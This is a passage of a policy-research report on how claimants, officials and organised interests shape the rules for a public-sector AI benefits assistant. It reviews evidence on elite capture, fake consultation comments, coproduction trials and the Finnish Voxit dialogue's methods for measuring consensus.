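*Does Elite Capture Matter?* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) estimated the losses from elite capture using a survey of nearly 4,000 households in 400 Indonesian villages. It compared leaders' families with other families at the same level of consumption. Formal leaders and their relatives were about 8 percentage points more likely to get free health insurance, 5 points more likely to get a cash transfer and 3 points more likely to get subsidised rice. Informal leaders, such as teachers and religious figures, were 6 to 7 points less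 likely to get each of these benefits. In a randomised trial of another programme, formal leaders had no advantage, even where only leaders attended the meeting to choose recipients.

A rough calculation shows why the capture they did find was cheap. Leaders' families were 15% of the population. In the health programme, where their advantage was largest, it raised their chance of a place by 0.08/0.42, or about a fifth. They were also only 9% richer than other families. Multiplying these figures gives the effect on how well off the average recipient was:

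0.15 × (0.08 / 0.42) × 0.09 ≈ 0.003

With capture, the average recipient was therefore at most about 0.3% richer than under fair selection. In a fuller model, removing the formal leaders' advantage raised the programmes' welfare gains by about half a percentage point of the maximum possible. Applying the existing means test more accurately would have raised them by more than 20 times as much.

These figures are reassuring about handing out benefits, but less so about writing rules. When a leader's cousin takes a place in a health scheme, most of the other places still go to people who need them, but a rule applies to everyone. If one confident member persuades the drafting group to drop the warning about transcripts, every user of the benefits assistant loses it. The elite in such a group are most likely to be claimants and advocates who already sit on advisory bodies and know the officials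 by name.

Bringing in more people may not reduce elites' control over the result. Sheely (2015) reports a randomised experiment in Kenya in which an environmental organisation mobilised residents to attend a local planning meeting. Participation rose a lot, but the final plans included no more of the projects that the residents or the organisation had asked for.

### Organised interests in open consultations

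Businesses and campaigners can influence a text without joining the group that writes it. US federal agencies normally publish a draft rule and invite comments from anyone. Yackee and Yackee analysed over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Although anyone could comment, business commenters influenced the content of the final rules and other commenters did not. Business also had more influence where it supplied a larger share of the comments. This may be because businesses sent more useful technical information.

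The number of comments is supposed to matter less than their content. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that US administrative law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Large totals still attract press coverage, and until September 2026 anyone could inflate them. A person who attached a file to a comment on regulations.gov could state that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the website added that number to its count. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this on one proposal, where the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day.

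Fake comments can also far outnumber real ones. The Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments in 2017, when it repealed its net neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press that the New York Attorney General's office found that nearly 18 million were fake. The broadband industry's campaign accounted for about 8.5 million of these and a single 19-year-old student for another 7.7 million, according to Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?* The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew their contractors were committing fraud, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*, so a company can apparently pay for fake support without ordering it.

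Bots reversed the apparent balance of opinion in a 2023 British consultation on smoking and youth vaping. The health department classed 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as fraudulent, and nearly all of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Four in five valid respondents supported restrictions, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). Press coverage described the bots as AI, but Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) explains that they ticked boxes and wrote no text.

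A Californian case from 2025 better shows what AI adds. The air-quality agency for the Los Angeles region proposed fees on gas furnaces and water heaters, and received more than 20,000 emails opposing the plan. They were sent through CiviClick, a company that sells AI help with writing individual letters to officials. Such letters are harder to spot than copies of a form letter. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that the agency asked a small sample of the supposed senders whether they had written. Of the five who replied, three said they knew nothing about the messages.

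The board rejected the plan by 7 votes to 5, and agency insiders thought the emails had influenced the decision. But the headline overstates the evidence. A federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any such rule in court, and many people at the board meeting objected to the cost. It is also unclear how much of the text AI wrote.

Some automated comments come from real people who hold the views expressed. Planning Magazine mentions a British service that takes a person's objection to housing projects and sends it to every project under review. An agency that counted comments would have to decide whether to treat that person's objections as one comment or many.

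### Patient groups with industry funding

An organised interest may gain more from one trusted representative than from 20,000 emails. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) invites patient organisations to give evidence when it decides which treatments to recommend, and the health service must provide the treatments it recommends. Mandeville, Barker and colleagues (2019), in *Financial interests of patient organisations contributing to technology assessment*, traced the funding of 53 organisations that had contributed to 41 appraisals. Of these, 38 had taken money from the maker of the treatment or of a competing product in the year they contributed or the year before.

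NICE's committees knew about only 30 of the 144 financial interests that the researchers found. NICE's policy did not require disclosure of another 71, because it applied only when an organisation nominated an expert to give evidence. The organisations' representatives should have declared the remaining 43 but did not.

It is much less clear that the money changed what the groups said or what NICE decided. Mandeville and colleagues tested for an effect on decisions, but had too few cases for a clear answer. *Association between commercial funding of Canadian patient groups and their views* (Lexchin, 2019) compared submissions about drugs that public plans were considering. Groups were positive in 191 of the 216 submissions where they had a tie to the drug's maker, and in 22 of the 23 where they declared no industry ties. Patients may well want new treatments regardless of who funds their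 charity, but 23 submissions is a small comparison group, and companies can choose to fund groups that already agree with them. Mandeville and colleagues also cite a study in which organisations with money from opioid makers were more likely to oppose American guidelines on prescribing opioids.

A similar conflict could arise over the benefits assistant. Under the claimant's draft, the assistant tells users to phone an adviser who does not work for the agency. If the city paid an advice charity for each call, the charity would profit from that rule even if it sincerely believed in it. The rule might still be good, but the other drafters should know about the payments before they vote.

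### How organisers can decide the outcome

Organisers can determine a result through the questions they ask, even if they don't want any particular result. Suppose the city asks its drafting group, "How should the assistant explain the duty to declare earnings?" A claimant who wants the agency to stop keeping transcripts cannot say so in answering that question. The agency has narrowed the discussion before anyone speaks, whereas Pandey and Saxena's legibility trap concerns how an agency records what people say.

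Organisers of online dialogues often write the opening statements, which participants vote on before adding their own. If every opening statement is about tone, many of the later ones probably will be too. Moderators then need rules for removing statements, as in the Finnish dialogue. A ban on off-topic statements could exclude "hire more advisers". A ban on duplicates lets a moderator decide that "warn me first" and "tell me who reads this" mean the same thing, although only the first settles how the assistant should open.

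Finally, someone has to decide how much agreement is enough. Suppose 20 claimants and 80 other residents vote on each of three statements separately, so a person can support two that conflict.

| Statement | Claimants in favour (of 20) | Other residents in favour (of 80) | Total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open with the warning about transcripts | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Open with the duty to declare | 4 | 58 | 62 |
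| Use plain language | 18 | 72 | 90 |

If the organisers accept any statement with a majority and resolve conflicts between statements in favour of the one with the higher total, the assistant opens with the duty to declare. If they require a majority among claimants and also among other residents, it opens with the warning. If they require 70% of all participants, only the statement on plain language passes, and officials choose the opening themselves. Each cut-off is defensible, but if the organisers set it after seeing the votes, they are choosing the assistant's rule themselves.

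There is little direct evidence on organisers. Mansuri and Rao found only a few studies of the facilitators who work with communities. In these studies, facilitators strongly influenced the preferences people stated, and people often said what they thought the facilitator wanted to hear. The studies come from development projects, where villagers may hope a facilitator will bring money. But claimants talking to staff of the agency that pays their benefits have at least as much reason to try to please them.

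### Influence on expert drafters

Officials who draft rules also hear mostly from organised interests. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* describes a study by Wagner, Barnes and Peters of 90 US Environmental Protection Agency proceedings on toxic substances. Regulated firms sent the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings with decision-makers. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, reports that industry submitted 81% of the comments on the agency's toxic air pollution rules, while public interest groups submitted 4%.

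Review by other parts of government doesn't necessarily correct this. Haeder and Yackee studied the White House office that reviews draft rules and found that more lobbying led to more extensive changes and that the process tended to favour business, according to a summary by the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group. Elected politicians may not restore the balance either. *Policy Influence* found that lobbying coalitions did better when they had more members of Congress on their side, and that legislators sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions. These findings weaken the argument that officials and legislators can safely settle a specification between them.

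A benefits office buys from its AI vendor rather than regulating it, so the vendor's influence is likely to be less visible than industry's influence on an environmental regulator. The vendor might supply a template for the assistant's instructions, and a busy official might change little besides the agency's name. If the vendor pays for every word the model produces, it has a reason to prefer short answers, and the warning about transcripts might disappear from the template without anyone having argued against it.

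Companies can also influence the technical standards that agencies rely on. The European Union's AI Act leaves much of its technical detail to standards, many of which are drafted by a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Once the EU formally accepts a standard, a developer that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Experts join the work through national standards bodies, and their employers often pay for their time. A large AI company can afford to keep engineers on such a committee for years, while a claimants' group would struggle to send one person. The committees do need the companies' knowledge, and attendance alone doesn't prove that companies get their way. But a critic who worries about a charity's influence on a claimants' panel should also worry about companies' influence on standards.

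### Safeguards and what they cost

There is some evidence on disclosure, mostly about how it fails. NICE's committees missed most of the interests because NICE asked too few organisations and some of those it asked did not answer fully. *How are patient inputs considered in HTA?*, a study of NICE's appraisals for very rare diseases, found that in 5 of 15 submissions NICE's form covered links with the tobacco industry instead of funding from the industry that makes the treatments. Even complete disclosure might change little, since everyone who declared an interest at the start of a NICE meeting could stay and give evidence. A short disclosure form barely reduces openness, but a small claimants' group might give up if it had to produce several years of accounts.

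The vaping consultation shows that identity checks can matter. Such checks also give organisers more power, because whoever decides which responses are fake can change the result. The researchers who studied that consultation could not independently verify the department's classification. For benefit claimants, checks would make the process much less open, because some would say nothing if they had to give the agency their names. An independent body could post each claimant a single-use code and keep the names to itself, but people who had been too frightened to claim would not receive one.

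Neither measure helps against a campaign of real people, and agencies should be careful about discounting such campaigns. According to *Policy Influence*, public interest coalitions run most of them, so ignoring mass comments would mainly hurt groups that already have less access to officials.

Random selection makes it much harder to pack a meeting, because an organised interest cannot choose who receives an invitation. But lobbyists can still approach members once they are selected, and the organisers still write the question. A lottery also turns away the claimant who lost money after mentioning a cleaning job and badly wants to take part. There is better evidence that reserved seats reduce elite dominance. Mansuri and Rao report broadly positive results from Indian village councils that set aside seats for women and disadvantaged groups, although they found almost no evaluations of similar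 quotas in community development projects.

A published log of rejected statements, with a reason for each, would let outsiders check the moderators. It would take staff time, and some entries would need editing to protect privacy. The log could also favour firms over individuals. American agencies have to respond to detailed comments to satisfy the courts, which favours the firms that can afford to write them. A city should therefore explain why it rejected a claimant's one-line objection as carefully as it answers a vendor's twenty-page submission.

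### An experiment on capture

Researchers could compare the two ways of drafting directly by asking several dozen small groups of claimants, and a similar number of small teams of officials, to write the assistant's rules on earnings. Half of the groups and half of the teams, chosen at random, would meet a persuasive advocate for a rule that sent users to one named charity. Separately, each group or team would start from one of two sets of draft statements, one emphasising the duty to declare and the other privacy. Participants would know beforehand that the study concerned influence, and would learn the details afterwards.

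Judges who did not know who wrote each text would record whether it included the advocate's rule and which sentence came first. If the advocate swayed officials and claimants equally often, the risk of lobbying would be no reason to prefer expert drafting. If the opening statements changed the texts more than the advocate did, a city would do better to spend its money on an independent organiser than on identity checks. The experiment would not measure the influence that vendors gain over years of contracts, so researchers should also compare agencies' finished specifications with the templates their vendors supplied.

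## Whether involving users improves public services

Even representative, independent drafters may not improve a service. Researchers have studied user involvement in public services for decades, but most have described how people took part rather than whether the services improved.

### What the reviews found

Voorberg and colleagues reviewed 122 studies, of which only 24 reported whether coproduction had met a specific goal. More than half did not name a goal, and the reviewers suspected that researchers treat involving citizens as a virtue in itself. The reported results were mixed. In one study, treatment for heart failure improved when patients helped produce their care. In another, a Japanese waste scheme achieved little because households didn't sort their rubbish. About 85% of the studies were case studies, which can rarely show what would have happened without citizen involvement.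 Voorberg and colleagues therefore declined to say whether coproduction is beneficial.

A later review of 88 publications was more favourable, finding that co-creation led to better services and more democratic governance, though not necessarily to better relations between citizens and government. The last finding gives agencies less reason to expect that a drafting group will repair claimants' trust.

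*Evaluating health service outcomes of public involvement in health service design* (Lloyd, Kenny and Hyett, 2021) reviewed 90 projects in rich countries. Fewer than half had evaluated their results, and only one had measured how public involvement changed the design. In that project, about 45% of the ideas were new, feasible and usable in some form. None of the 90 projects reached "empower", the highest level on the review's participation scale, so this literature contains almost no evidence on what happens when the public has the final say.

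Randomised trials are better at isolating causes. *Consumer engagement in health care policy, research and services* reviewed 23 of them, with 136,265 participants. Four large trials provided evidence that involving users in services for pregnant women reduced deaths among newborns, but not among mothers. The users helped deliver the services as well as develop them, so the trials can't show that better design reduced these deaths. The reviewers judged that all 23 trials had a moderate or high risk of bias, which a large number of participants does not correct.

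In *Identifying evidence of effectiveness in the co-creation of research*, Halvorsrud, Kucharska and colleagues pooled 26 studies of health projects that researchers had designed or carried out with patients or residents. The average benefit was moderate for community outcomes such as social support (0.56 standard deviations), and small for physical health (0.25) and healthy behaviour (0.14). The overall effect on mental health was unclear. Only half of the studies were randomised, results varied widely, and few studies followed people for long. If the comparison group received no similar programme, a benefit may have come from the programme itself rather than from participants' role in designing it.

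### Choosing quality indicators in Quebec

A better test would give two groups of people the same task and add users to only one group. *Involving patients in setting priorities for healthcare improvement* (Boivin, Lehoux and colleagues, 2014) reports such a trial in a Quebec region of 145,000 people. The regional health authority had told its six local health centres to choose priorities for improving care for chronic diseases such as diabetes. The choices mattered because the authority wrote them into its contracts with the centres. The task resembles choosing evaluation criteria for an AI assistant, since in both cases people decide what counts as good performance.

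Every centre chose from the same list of 37 quality indicators, which experts had largely determined. The researchers found 1,489 indicators in earlier work and kept 801. A panel of two physicians, two managers and an information specialist then rated these, partly on whether existing information systems could measure them. Nine patients and 11 professionals checked the shortened list, and their comments led to two additions. Patients in the trial were therefore unlikely to see indicators for aspects of care that the systems could not record.

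Before the random assignment, 83 patients from all six communities spent a day discussing their care, and each voted for five indicators. In three communities, the professionals then saw these votes and spent two days choosing priorities with five or six of the patients. In the other three, the professionals deliberated for two days among themselves and never saw the votes.

Communities that included patients gave more weight to access to primary care, support for self-care, patients' involvement in treatment decisions, and partnerships with community organisations. Communities of professionals alone put more emphasis on reducing emergency visits, collaboration between health organisations, and the technical quality of care for single diseases. Getting a timely appointment was the patients' second most important priority, but none of the professionals who deliberated alone chose it.

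Boivin and colleagues measured agreement between patients and professionals as a correlation, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It rose from 0.27 to 0.69 in the communities that involved patients, and from 0.18 to 0.19 in the others. Both patients and professionals changed their views. For example, patients initially favoured respect and empathy but dropped them when few professionals supported them. This agreement is partly a compromise among the participants, and patients who didn't take part might not have accepted it.

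Involving patients added 17% to the cost, or $9,427 per community, mostly for compensating them, recruiting them and hiring a facilitator. Reaching agreement took 10% longer. Both increases are modest for a document that governs a service for years. The professionals were just as willing to use the indicators they had chosen with patients.

The trial is weaker evidence for coproduction than it first appears. Professionals in the comparison group heard nothing from patients, whereas a sensible official would at least survey claimants before drafting a specification. Some or most of the change may have come from showing professionals the patients' votes. To find out, the researchers would have needed a third group of communities where professionals saw the votes but met no patients.

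The researchers also did not test whether the new priorities improved anyone's care. *The impact of patient advisors on healthcare outcomes* calls this the most rigorous study in its review, but notes that nobody could tell whether local officials would carry out the recommendations. The study covered only six communities, and the patients who joined the professionals had more education than those who only voted. About 59% of those who joined had been to college or university, compared with 42% of all the patients.

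### Ranking the poor in Indonesia

*Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) reports a much larger trial which, unlike the Quebec trial, included a way to check the results against an outside measure. The Indonesian government wanted to give about $3 to poor households in 640 sub-villages, neighbourhoods averaging 54 households, and had fixed the number of recipients for each one in advance. The researchers randomly assigned each sub-village to one of three ways of choosing the recipients.

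In the first, officials visited every household and recorded 49 characteristics, such as the type of roof and whether the family owned a motorbike. A formula then predicted each household's consumption per person, and the households with the lowest predictions got the money. On average, the formula's indicators explained only about 48% of the variation in consumption.

In the second, residents ranked their neighbours at a meeting. A facilitator hung a string, with one end for the poorest and the other for the best off, and held up cards with the names of two households. Residents said which was better off, and the facilitator then added the rest of the sub-village's households to the string one at a time. The government promised not to interfere with the ranking.

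In the third method, a hybrid, residents held the same meeting but knew that officials would check the result. The officials surveyed the households ranked poorest, taking 50% more households than there were payments, and then used the formula to choose the recipients.

Alatas and colleagues had already surveyed a sample of households about their consumption. They counted an error whenever a household below a poverty line of about $2 per person per day (adjusted for local prices) did not receive the money, or one above it did.

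| Method | Households misclassified | Complaints in the comment box, per sub-village | Administrative cost per sub-village |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 30% | 1.7 | $146 |
| Residents' ranking | 33% | 0.6 | $65 |
| Hybrid | 33% | 1.1 | $166 |

By the government's measure, the residents did slightly worse than the formula. The difference was only weakly significant and came mainly from households near the poverty line. The residents were at least as good as the formula at finding the very poorest. In simulations of a larger programme, the choice of method made no significant difference to the poverty rate.

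Residents and their leaders preferred the ranking. About 94% of sub-village heads considered it an appropriate method, compared with 57% for the formula. Residents shown the list of recipients wanted to add about a third fewer households, and remove about half as many, when the list came from the ranking rather than the formula. Satisfaction was no lower in places where only a few local leaders had done the ranking, so residents' preference did not depend on having attended the meeting.

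The hybrid cost the most, misclassified as many households as the residents' ranking, and left residents no more satisfied than the formula did. It was meant to stop local elites from favouring their relatives, which turned out not to be a problem here. An agency that has an expert rewrite claimants' drafts may similarly pay for both processes and lose the main advantage of each.

### When an error is a disagreement

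The residents' error rate was three percentage points higher than the formula's, a small difference that amounts to about 1.6 households in a sub-village of 54. Because the number of payments was fixed, giving one to a household just above the line instead of one just below it produces two errors. The difference is therefore less than one such swap per sub-village.

Suppose the poverty line is 320,000 rupiah per person per month. A widow consumes 330,000 and the couple next door consume 310,000 each. Their neighbours give the widow the payment because she has less chance of earning more if something goes wrong. This counts as two errors under the government's measure, paying the widow and leaving out the couple, even though the neighbours may have known exactly what everyone consumed.

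Alatas and colleagues found that, at the same level of consumption, residents ranked widows as poorer than other people, and large households and those with influential relatives as richer. Lack of information does not seem to have been the main reason for these differences. Residents' opinions of their neighbours helped to predict consumption even after the researchers took account of everything in the formula, so residents knew things that the formula missed.

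The researchers had also asked people to place their own households on a six-step ladder from poorest to richest. The residents' rankings matched these answers better than the formula did, with a correlation of about 0.45 compared with 0.34. The rankings matched neighbours' confidential opinions even more closely, but this is less impressive because a ranking by neighbours ought to agree with what neighbours think.

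Some errors reflected the order in which households came up rather than local values about poverty. The facilitators drew names at random, and households that came up last were about 5 percentage points more likely to get the money than those that came up first. The meetings lasted an average of 1.7 hours, and residents probably got tired, as would a group of claimants working through forty rules in an evening.

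A legislature is also entitled to define poverty as low consumption. If it had, using the residents' ranking would have implemented the law slightly less accurately, however fair the residents thought it was. The argument that an apparent error is really a disagreement about the standard is strongest where the law doesn't set one, as is probably the case for the order of the benefits assistant's first two sentences.

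If the city compared the two drafts on cash earnings, the result could depend on what it measured. An official would probably count how many users declared their earnings within a month, while a claimant might count how many reached an independent adviser before telling the agency anything. The official's draft could easily do better on the first measure and the claimant's on the second. If the city used only the official's measure, it would conclude that claimants write bad rules, even though they had written good rules for a different purpose.

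Some results would count as failures for both the official and the claimant, though. If the warning about transcripts scared people so much that they never declared anything and later owed large sums, a claimant who wanted to keep others out of trouble would have to admit that the rule had failed. Researchers can separate such mistakes from disagreements by asking officials and claimants beforehand which results they would each consider failures.

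### Community monitoring in Uganda and elsewhere

The economists Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson studied a scheme that began in Uganda in 2004. Residents received information about their local clinic's performance, discussed it at meetings and drew up plans with the staff. Deaths among children under five fell, infants gained weight and more children were immunised. The sample was 75 rural dispensaries, according to J-PAL's summary of the research, *Community-Based Monitoring of Primary Healthcare Providers in Uganda*.

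*Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026) reports a 2014 attempt to repeat the scheme as closely as possible, again in Uganda. The trial compared 187 health centres, some with the scheme and some without. Facilitators presented each community with a report card on its clinic, at meetings attended by an average of 100 people. Residents and staff made separate plans, then met to write a "social contract" setting out what each side would do. Facilitators returned every six months to check progress.

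Twenty months later, the researchers found no effect on child deaths, other health outcomes or the use of clinics. Residents were not monitoring the staff any more closely. The quality of treatment and patients' satisfaction improved, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The clearest gains were in things the staff controlled, such as giving patients privacy, explaining the diagnosis and keeping important drugs in stock.

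Raffler and colleagues conclude that the scheme influenced staff directly, without any pressure from residents. Treatment improved nearly twice as much where government health officials had attended the meetings. The officials chose which meetings to attend, so their attendance may not have caused the difference, but the result would fit with staff worrying more about their superiors than about their patients.

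Two similar trials in Indonesia and Tanzania, part of the Transparency for Development programme, found no effect on health. Raffler and colleagues compared these with their own trial and three others, and noticed that the results depended on how bad conditions were at the start. Clinic use rose only in the three places with the highest child mortality, between 78 and 145 deaths per 1,000 births. The rate in the other three was between 28 and 59. If starting conditions made no difference, three successes out of six would fall in the three worst places only one time in 20. This pattern is suggestive, but the researchers spotted it after seeing the results, and the countries differ in many other ways.

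Their own trial gives the idea some further support, because child deaths fell in the areas where mortality had been highest. Across Uganda, the child mortality rate had halved from 117 to 59 in the decade between the two trials. Getting more sick children to come to a clinic can save many lives only while many of them are not already coming.

Critics of participation without binding power might offer another explanation, that residents had little reason to watch staff because they could not discipline those who broke the social contract. This could well explain why the later scheme produced no pressure. It explains the difference between the trials less convincingly, since the first scheme was almost the same.

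### Which results carry over to rules for AI

In the Ugandan trials, residents tried to improve the delivery of a service by getting nurses to turn up and treat people properly. Claimants who write a specification would instead be setting rules for a model. The failure to mobilise residents is therefore weak evidence against letting claimants write the rules. It is much stronger evidence against relying on claimants to notice and protest if an official changes the rules after launch.

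Starting conditions probably matter for AI specifications too. If officials' draft for the benefits assistant is already clear and accurate, claimants can't improve it much. They are likely to add more where the existing service regularly fails people, so an agency building several assistants should try coproduction first on the one that replaces its worst service.

The trial in Quebec is most relevant to choosing evaluation criteria for AI. It shows that users can change what professionals count as good performance, at a moderate cost. Because the patients chose from indicators that experts had already written, the trial did not test whether users can turn a criterion into wording that a model will apply correctly.

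Only part of the Indonesian result applies. Residents could judge who was poor because they saw their neighbours every day, and a drafting group would have no such knowledge of the strangers who will use the assistant. But claimants and officials may well disagree about what a good answer is, just as villagers and the government disagreed about what poverty is. Some of the "mistakes" the city finds in claimants' rules will probably be disagreements of this kind.

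The evidence most relevant to the assistant's wording concerns leaflets. *Consumer engagement in health care policy, research and services* found that when patients helped to develop information for other patients, the material was more relevant and easier to read and understand, and could improve readers' knowledge. Like the assistant, a leaflet has to make sense to someone who may be worried and in a hurry. But people who write a leaflet control every word, whereas a model composes its own answers, so claimants would need to read a good sample of those answers as well as the rules. Even clear answers might not change what claimants do, since the woman who cleaned for cash could understand the duty to declare perfectly and still be too frightened to act on it.

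### A trial of drafts by their results

To find out whether claimants write better rules, a city would have to put different specifications into use and see what happened to the people who relied on them. Suppose it had ten teams write the assistant's rules on earnings in each of four ways:

- Officials draft alone.
- Officials draft after reading a survey of claimants.
- Officials and claimants draft together.
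- Officials and claimants draft together, and an official then revises the text without consulting the claimants again.

The second method would supply the comparison that the Quebec trial lacked, and the fourth would test whether the hybrid that failed in Indonesia also fails for specifications. Each method needs several teams. With only one team per method, even thousands of conversations would not show the city whether a difference in results came from the method or from one team that happened to write well.

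Lawyers would check that all 40 texts were lawful. The city would then load them into copies of the same model and randomly assign each consenting user to one copy. Before launch, officials and claimants would each list the results they regarded as success or failure, such as declarations made promptly, correct payments, penalties, and people who left the chat after the first sentence. An independent researcher would collect these results six months later. Agency records would miss earnings that people had never declared, so the researcher would also need a confidential survey.

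If officials who had read the survey did as well as the joint teams on both lists, involving claimants in the drafting would not improve the rules, and the case for involving them would have to rest on legitimacy. If the joint teams did better on both, supporters of expert drafting could no longer argue that it produces a better service. If joint drafts did better on the claimants' list but worse on the officials', that would mean the two groups want different things from the assistant, and elected councillors would have to decide between them.

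## Turning citizens' statements into rules a model can follow

People seldom express their views on AI as instructions to a model. They are more likely to say that AI worries them, or that companies shouldn't get their data. In 2025 the Finnish fund Sitra and the technology consultancy Reaktor collected thousands of such views and tried to turn them into a rulebook for public services. *Demokraattinen tekoäly Suomessa* (Härkönen, Hantula and Aalto, 2026) describes the project step by step, including what went wrong.

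### Who took part and what they were asked

The dialogue ran from 5 to 28 September 2025 on Voxit, a Finnish adaptation of the American open-source platform Polis. Sitra first posted invitations to 10,000 people drawn at random from the population register, then advertised on news sites and social media and emailed officials, companies and associations. The organisers wanted as many participants as possible, not a representative sample. They do not report how many of the 10,000 responded, so readers can't use the random sample to judge how far the people who came through advertisements differed from other Finns. The organisers blocked traffic from abroad, but nobody had to log in, so one person could probably have voted from several devices.

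Sitra counted 6,429 participants and 352,929 votes, an average of about 55 votes per person. The average is misleading because more than a thousand people voted only once and only about half voted more than 20 times.

To write the opening statements, the team merged existing texts, including the EU's data-protection regulation, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the principles of two Finnish cities, into 13 principles. It then sorted 75 statements under these principles. The statements came from an American exercise that *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) used to train a model. After much cutting and rewriting, the team had 20 opening statements, plus five background statements such as "I am under 20". It ran out of time to check whether the final list still reflected the 13 principles.

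Most of the opening statements were about whether public services should use AI, and for what. One was a proposal to let AI automatically grant every benefit a person is legally entitled to, and another read "I would like to have a personal AI doctor on my phone". Few described how an assistant should answer people. An exception was the statement that AI must always suggest the most suitable service, even if it costs society more. The team had avoided single uses of AI because it thought general rules would be hard to draw from them. But as Härkönen and colleagues point out, opening statements show participants how concrete their own proposals should be. The organisers may therefore have caused some of the vagueness that later made the rules hard to write.

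### Which proposals reached a vote

Participants proposed more than 560 statements, and the moderators published 169 of them (171 by another of Sitra's counts). The organisers had agreed to stop at 200 so that voting would not become a chore. Moderators rejected most of the unpublished statements because they repeated a published one or were too general to become rules. They rejected only a few for being offensive.

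An approval rate of about 30% is fairly normal. Gelauff (2026) studied 119 Polis conversations in *It Takes Three to Converse*. In the 112 conversations he could classify by type, organisers had approved about 38% of participants' statements.

The moderators also agreed that no sub-theme should take up more than a fifth of the published statements. In Sitra's later grouping, 55 citizen statements concerned AI in health, social care and other public administration, more than a quarter of all published statements. The moderators may have had narrower themes in mind, but then the effect of the limit depended on how they defined those themes.

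Moderators rejected one statement that read, in translation, "I don't want AI, I am 82 years old." They had a reason to leave it out, since a model can't follow it as an instruction, but it would be quite useful to an agency deciding whether to keep its telephone line. Its exclusion is a small example of what Pandey and Saxena call the legibility trap, because a refusal did not fit a project that was collecting material for rules.

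### How Polis-type voting forms opinion groups

Voxit shows participants one statement at a time, and they agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own statements but cannot reply to anyone else's. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls this a "minimally reflective process", which is a fair description because participants can vote without hearing any arguments.

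The software then sorts people by how they voted:

1. It makes a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement.
2. It reduces the table to a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike are close together. The technique is called principal component analysis.
3. It divides the map into clusters, trying between two and five, and reports the number that seems to fit best.

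The software normally excludes people who vote on fewer than seven statements, which in Finland meant 27% of participants. It divided the rest into two groups, which Sitra named "AI-positive" (868 people) and "AI-cautious" (3,799 people). The groups differed clearly on only one background statement, "I use AI rarely or not at all", which 27% of the AI-positive group and 66% of the AI-cautious group agreed with.

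The number of groups depends partly on the software. Polis's method always produces at least two groups, even if everyone broadly agrees, and three-quarters of the conversations in Gelauff's study ended with two. Each calculation also starts from the previous result, so the outcome can depend on the order in which votes arrive. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, their number changed in 42 of 112 conversations. He says organisers should run their own analysis before announcing how many groups the public is divided into, though he does not claim that his new numbers are better.

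An analyst did this at Sitra's request and found three groups: optimists (38%), critical adopters (24%) and sceptics (38%). The share of people classed as favourable to AI therefore doubled, from 19% of those the platform had grouped to 38%, although no votes had changed. Voxit has since replaced the Polis calculations with another program.

The software also chooses which statement each person sees next. The usual Polis formula favours new statements and those that attract agreement. Gelauff calculates that after ten votes, a statement everyone supports gets 121 times the weight of an otherwise similar one that everyone rejects. This weighting could make a public look more united than it is. It does not seem to have mattered much in Finland, where some very unpopular statements received more than 2,000 votes, about as many as the most popular ones.

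### Two ways to measure agreement

The Finnish team chose statements as material for the rulebook if at least a quarter of each group's members had voted on them (at least 217 AI-positive and 950 AI-cautious voters) and at least 60% of the voters in each group had voted the same way. Of the 194 statements, 61 met both conditions.

The team was not entirely strict. Its first example of an accepted statement, that AI must respect human rights, children's rights and the Finnish constitution, had only 838 voters in the AI-cautious group.

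Huang and colleagues instead ranked statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies together the estimated chance that a random member of each group agrees. With the smoothing that Polis uses, the estimate for one group is:

(1 + number agreeing) / (2 + number voting)

The extra 1 and 2 stop a handful of votes from producing an extreme result. A single vote in favour, for example, gives two-thirds instead of 100%. One Finnish statement said that data from AI in public services must not go to private companies. In the AI-positive group 73% of 666 voters agreed, or about 486 people, and in the AI-cautious group 93% of 1,577, or about 1,467. Its score is therefore:

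(487 / 668) × (1,468 / 1,579) ≈ 0.73 × 0.93 ≈ 0.68

The table applies both methods to five of the Finnish statements, all of which had enough voters.

| Statement (shortened) | AI-positive, agree | AI-cautious, agree | Consensus score | Passes the 60% condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human must review and answer for AI's use in decisions | 88% | 91% | 0.80 | Yes |
| Data must not go to private companies | 73% | 93% | 0.68 | Yes |
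| Prefer European language models to Chinese and American ones | 78% | 75% | 0.58 | Yes |
| AI may help assess the need for health care if a human decides | 89% | 52% | 0.46 | No |
| AI must not decide on livelihood, legal protection or health | 45% | 90% | 0.41 | No |

The American exercise in effect accepted statements that scored at least 0.723, so only the first of these would have been included. Huang and colleagues arrived at that cut-off by taking the highest-scoring statements until they had as many ideas as Anthropic's own constitution contained at the time.

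The methods can also rank statements differently. A statement backed by 60% of both groups passes the Finnish filter with a consensus score of only 0.36, while one backed by 59% of one group and 99% of the other fails the filter with a score of 0.58. A defect of the consensus score is that it falls as the number of groups rises. If 90% of every group agrees, the score is 0.81 with two groups, 0.73 with three and 0.66 with four. An agency that fixed a cut-off in advance could therefore lose a popular rule because the software found another group. The Finnish filter also keeps statements that both groups reject, which the agency can turn into prohibitions, whereas the consensus score is high only for statements that the groups agree with.

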